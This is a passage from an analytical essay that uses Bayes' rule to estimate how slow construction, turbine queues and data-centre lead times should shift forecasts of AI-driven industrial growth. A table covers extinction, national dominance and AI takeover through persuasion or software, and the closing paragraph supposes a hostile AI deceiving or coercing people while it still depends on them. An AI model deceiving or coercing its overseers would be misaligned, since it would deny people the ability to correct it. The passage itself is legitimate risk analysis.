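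Much of the wait for a turbine comes before manufacturing starts, because makers have sold their output years ahead. A government could get one power station built quickly by moving its order to the front of the queue, as the War Production Board did with steel, but it couldn't do this for a thousand power stations. Forecasting how fast the whole economy can grow therefore requires estimating how soon more turbine foundries can be built, and foundries are construction projects that face equipment queues too.

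### How far to move

The construction-robot record can't move a careful forecaster very far, because it is roughly what people on both sides would have expected. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that physical and organisational limits would slow building for many years even after AI could think as well as people, or that such an AI would quickly get around most of them. If the limits are that stubborn, a poor record for robots was almost certain, say 90 percent likely. If the missing ingredient was intelligence, the record would probably still have been poor, since the old robots had so little of it. Call that 60 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives

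(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

so the forecaster's belief in stubborn limits rises from 50 to 60 percent. Someone who thought the second figure should be 30 percent would go to 75. Anyone who already had construction robots in mind when forming a view should move less, or they would be counting the same evidence twice.

The table applies this to the main kinds of forecast and threat. The sizes are rough judgements.

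| Forecast or threat | Direction of change | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contractors adopt a new type of robot | Later | Five to eight years from the maker's founding to repeat use, where it succeeds |
| Human crews build or convert factories under AI direction | Almost none from the robots, but later if the project needs new power or chips | One to five years, depending on which equipment it is waiting for |
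| Industrial explosion without human workers | Later start, similar speed afterwards | Start two to four years later |
| Extinction caused by a self-sufficient AI | Less likely soon | An even chance within ten years falls to 40–46 percent |
| One country out-producing the rest | Smaller advantage at first | A two-year lead gives about 1.5 times the production instead of four times |
| Takeover through politics, persuasion or software | None | None |

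The two-to-four-year correction applies to industrial explosion forecasts in which robots do nearly all site work within about a year of the first capable models. Willow Run took about three years to go from groundbreaking to full output, even with a known product and top government priority, and ordinary contractors have taken longer to adopt far simpler machines. Binder already expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take four years, so his timetable needs less correction. The growth rate he forecasts after that hardly depends on how fast crews build. The IEA's lead times are a better argument against a fast start than the record of bricklaying robots.

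The pace of data-centre building also supports a slow start. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, doubling about every three years. That is very fast for heavy infrastructure, and about as fast as ordinary crews can build with today's AI and enormous budgets. It is about a third of the speed of Binder's fully automated economy. The table uses the same pace, a doubling time of 3.2 years, for the early stage of a race between countries, where a two-year lead multiplies production by 1.5. A country that can build a factory in nine months while its rival takes two years would have a further advantage that neither robots nor AI explains.

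A forecaster might start by giving self-sufficient AI an even chance of arriving within ten years, close to Cotra's view that it is more likely than not. This would follow if the forecaster put the chance at 30 percent if the limits on building are stubborn and 70 percent if they aren't, and thought the two cases equally likely. Raising the probability of stubborn limits from 50 to 60 percent would lower the overall chance to 46 percent, and raising it to 75 percent would lower the overall chance to 40 percent. Both results are far above Lee's estimate of under 10 percent in 20 years, so his estimate must rest mostly on reasons other than the limits on building.

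Forecasts of when AI will write software or do research by itself don't depend on construction robots, though they depend somewhat on data centres. A shortage of memory chips or power would leave AI companies with less computing for training and experiments. That could push those dates back, but it wouldn't affect systems already running.

The threats in the last row need no new buildings. Slow construction might even prolong the period when a capable AI needs people. That would give people more time to correct a problem, but it would also give a hostile AI more reason to deceive or coerce them.
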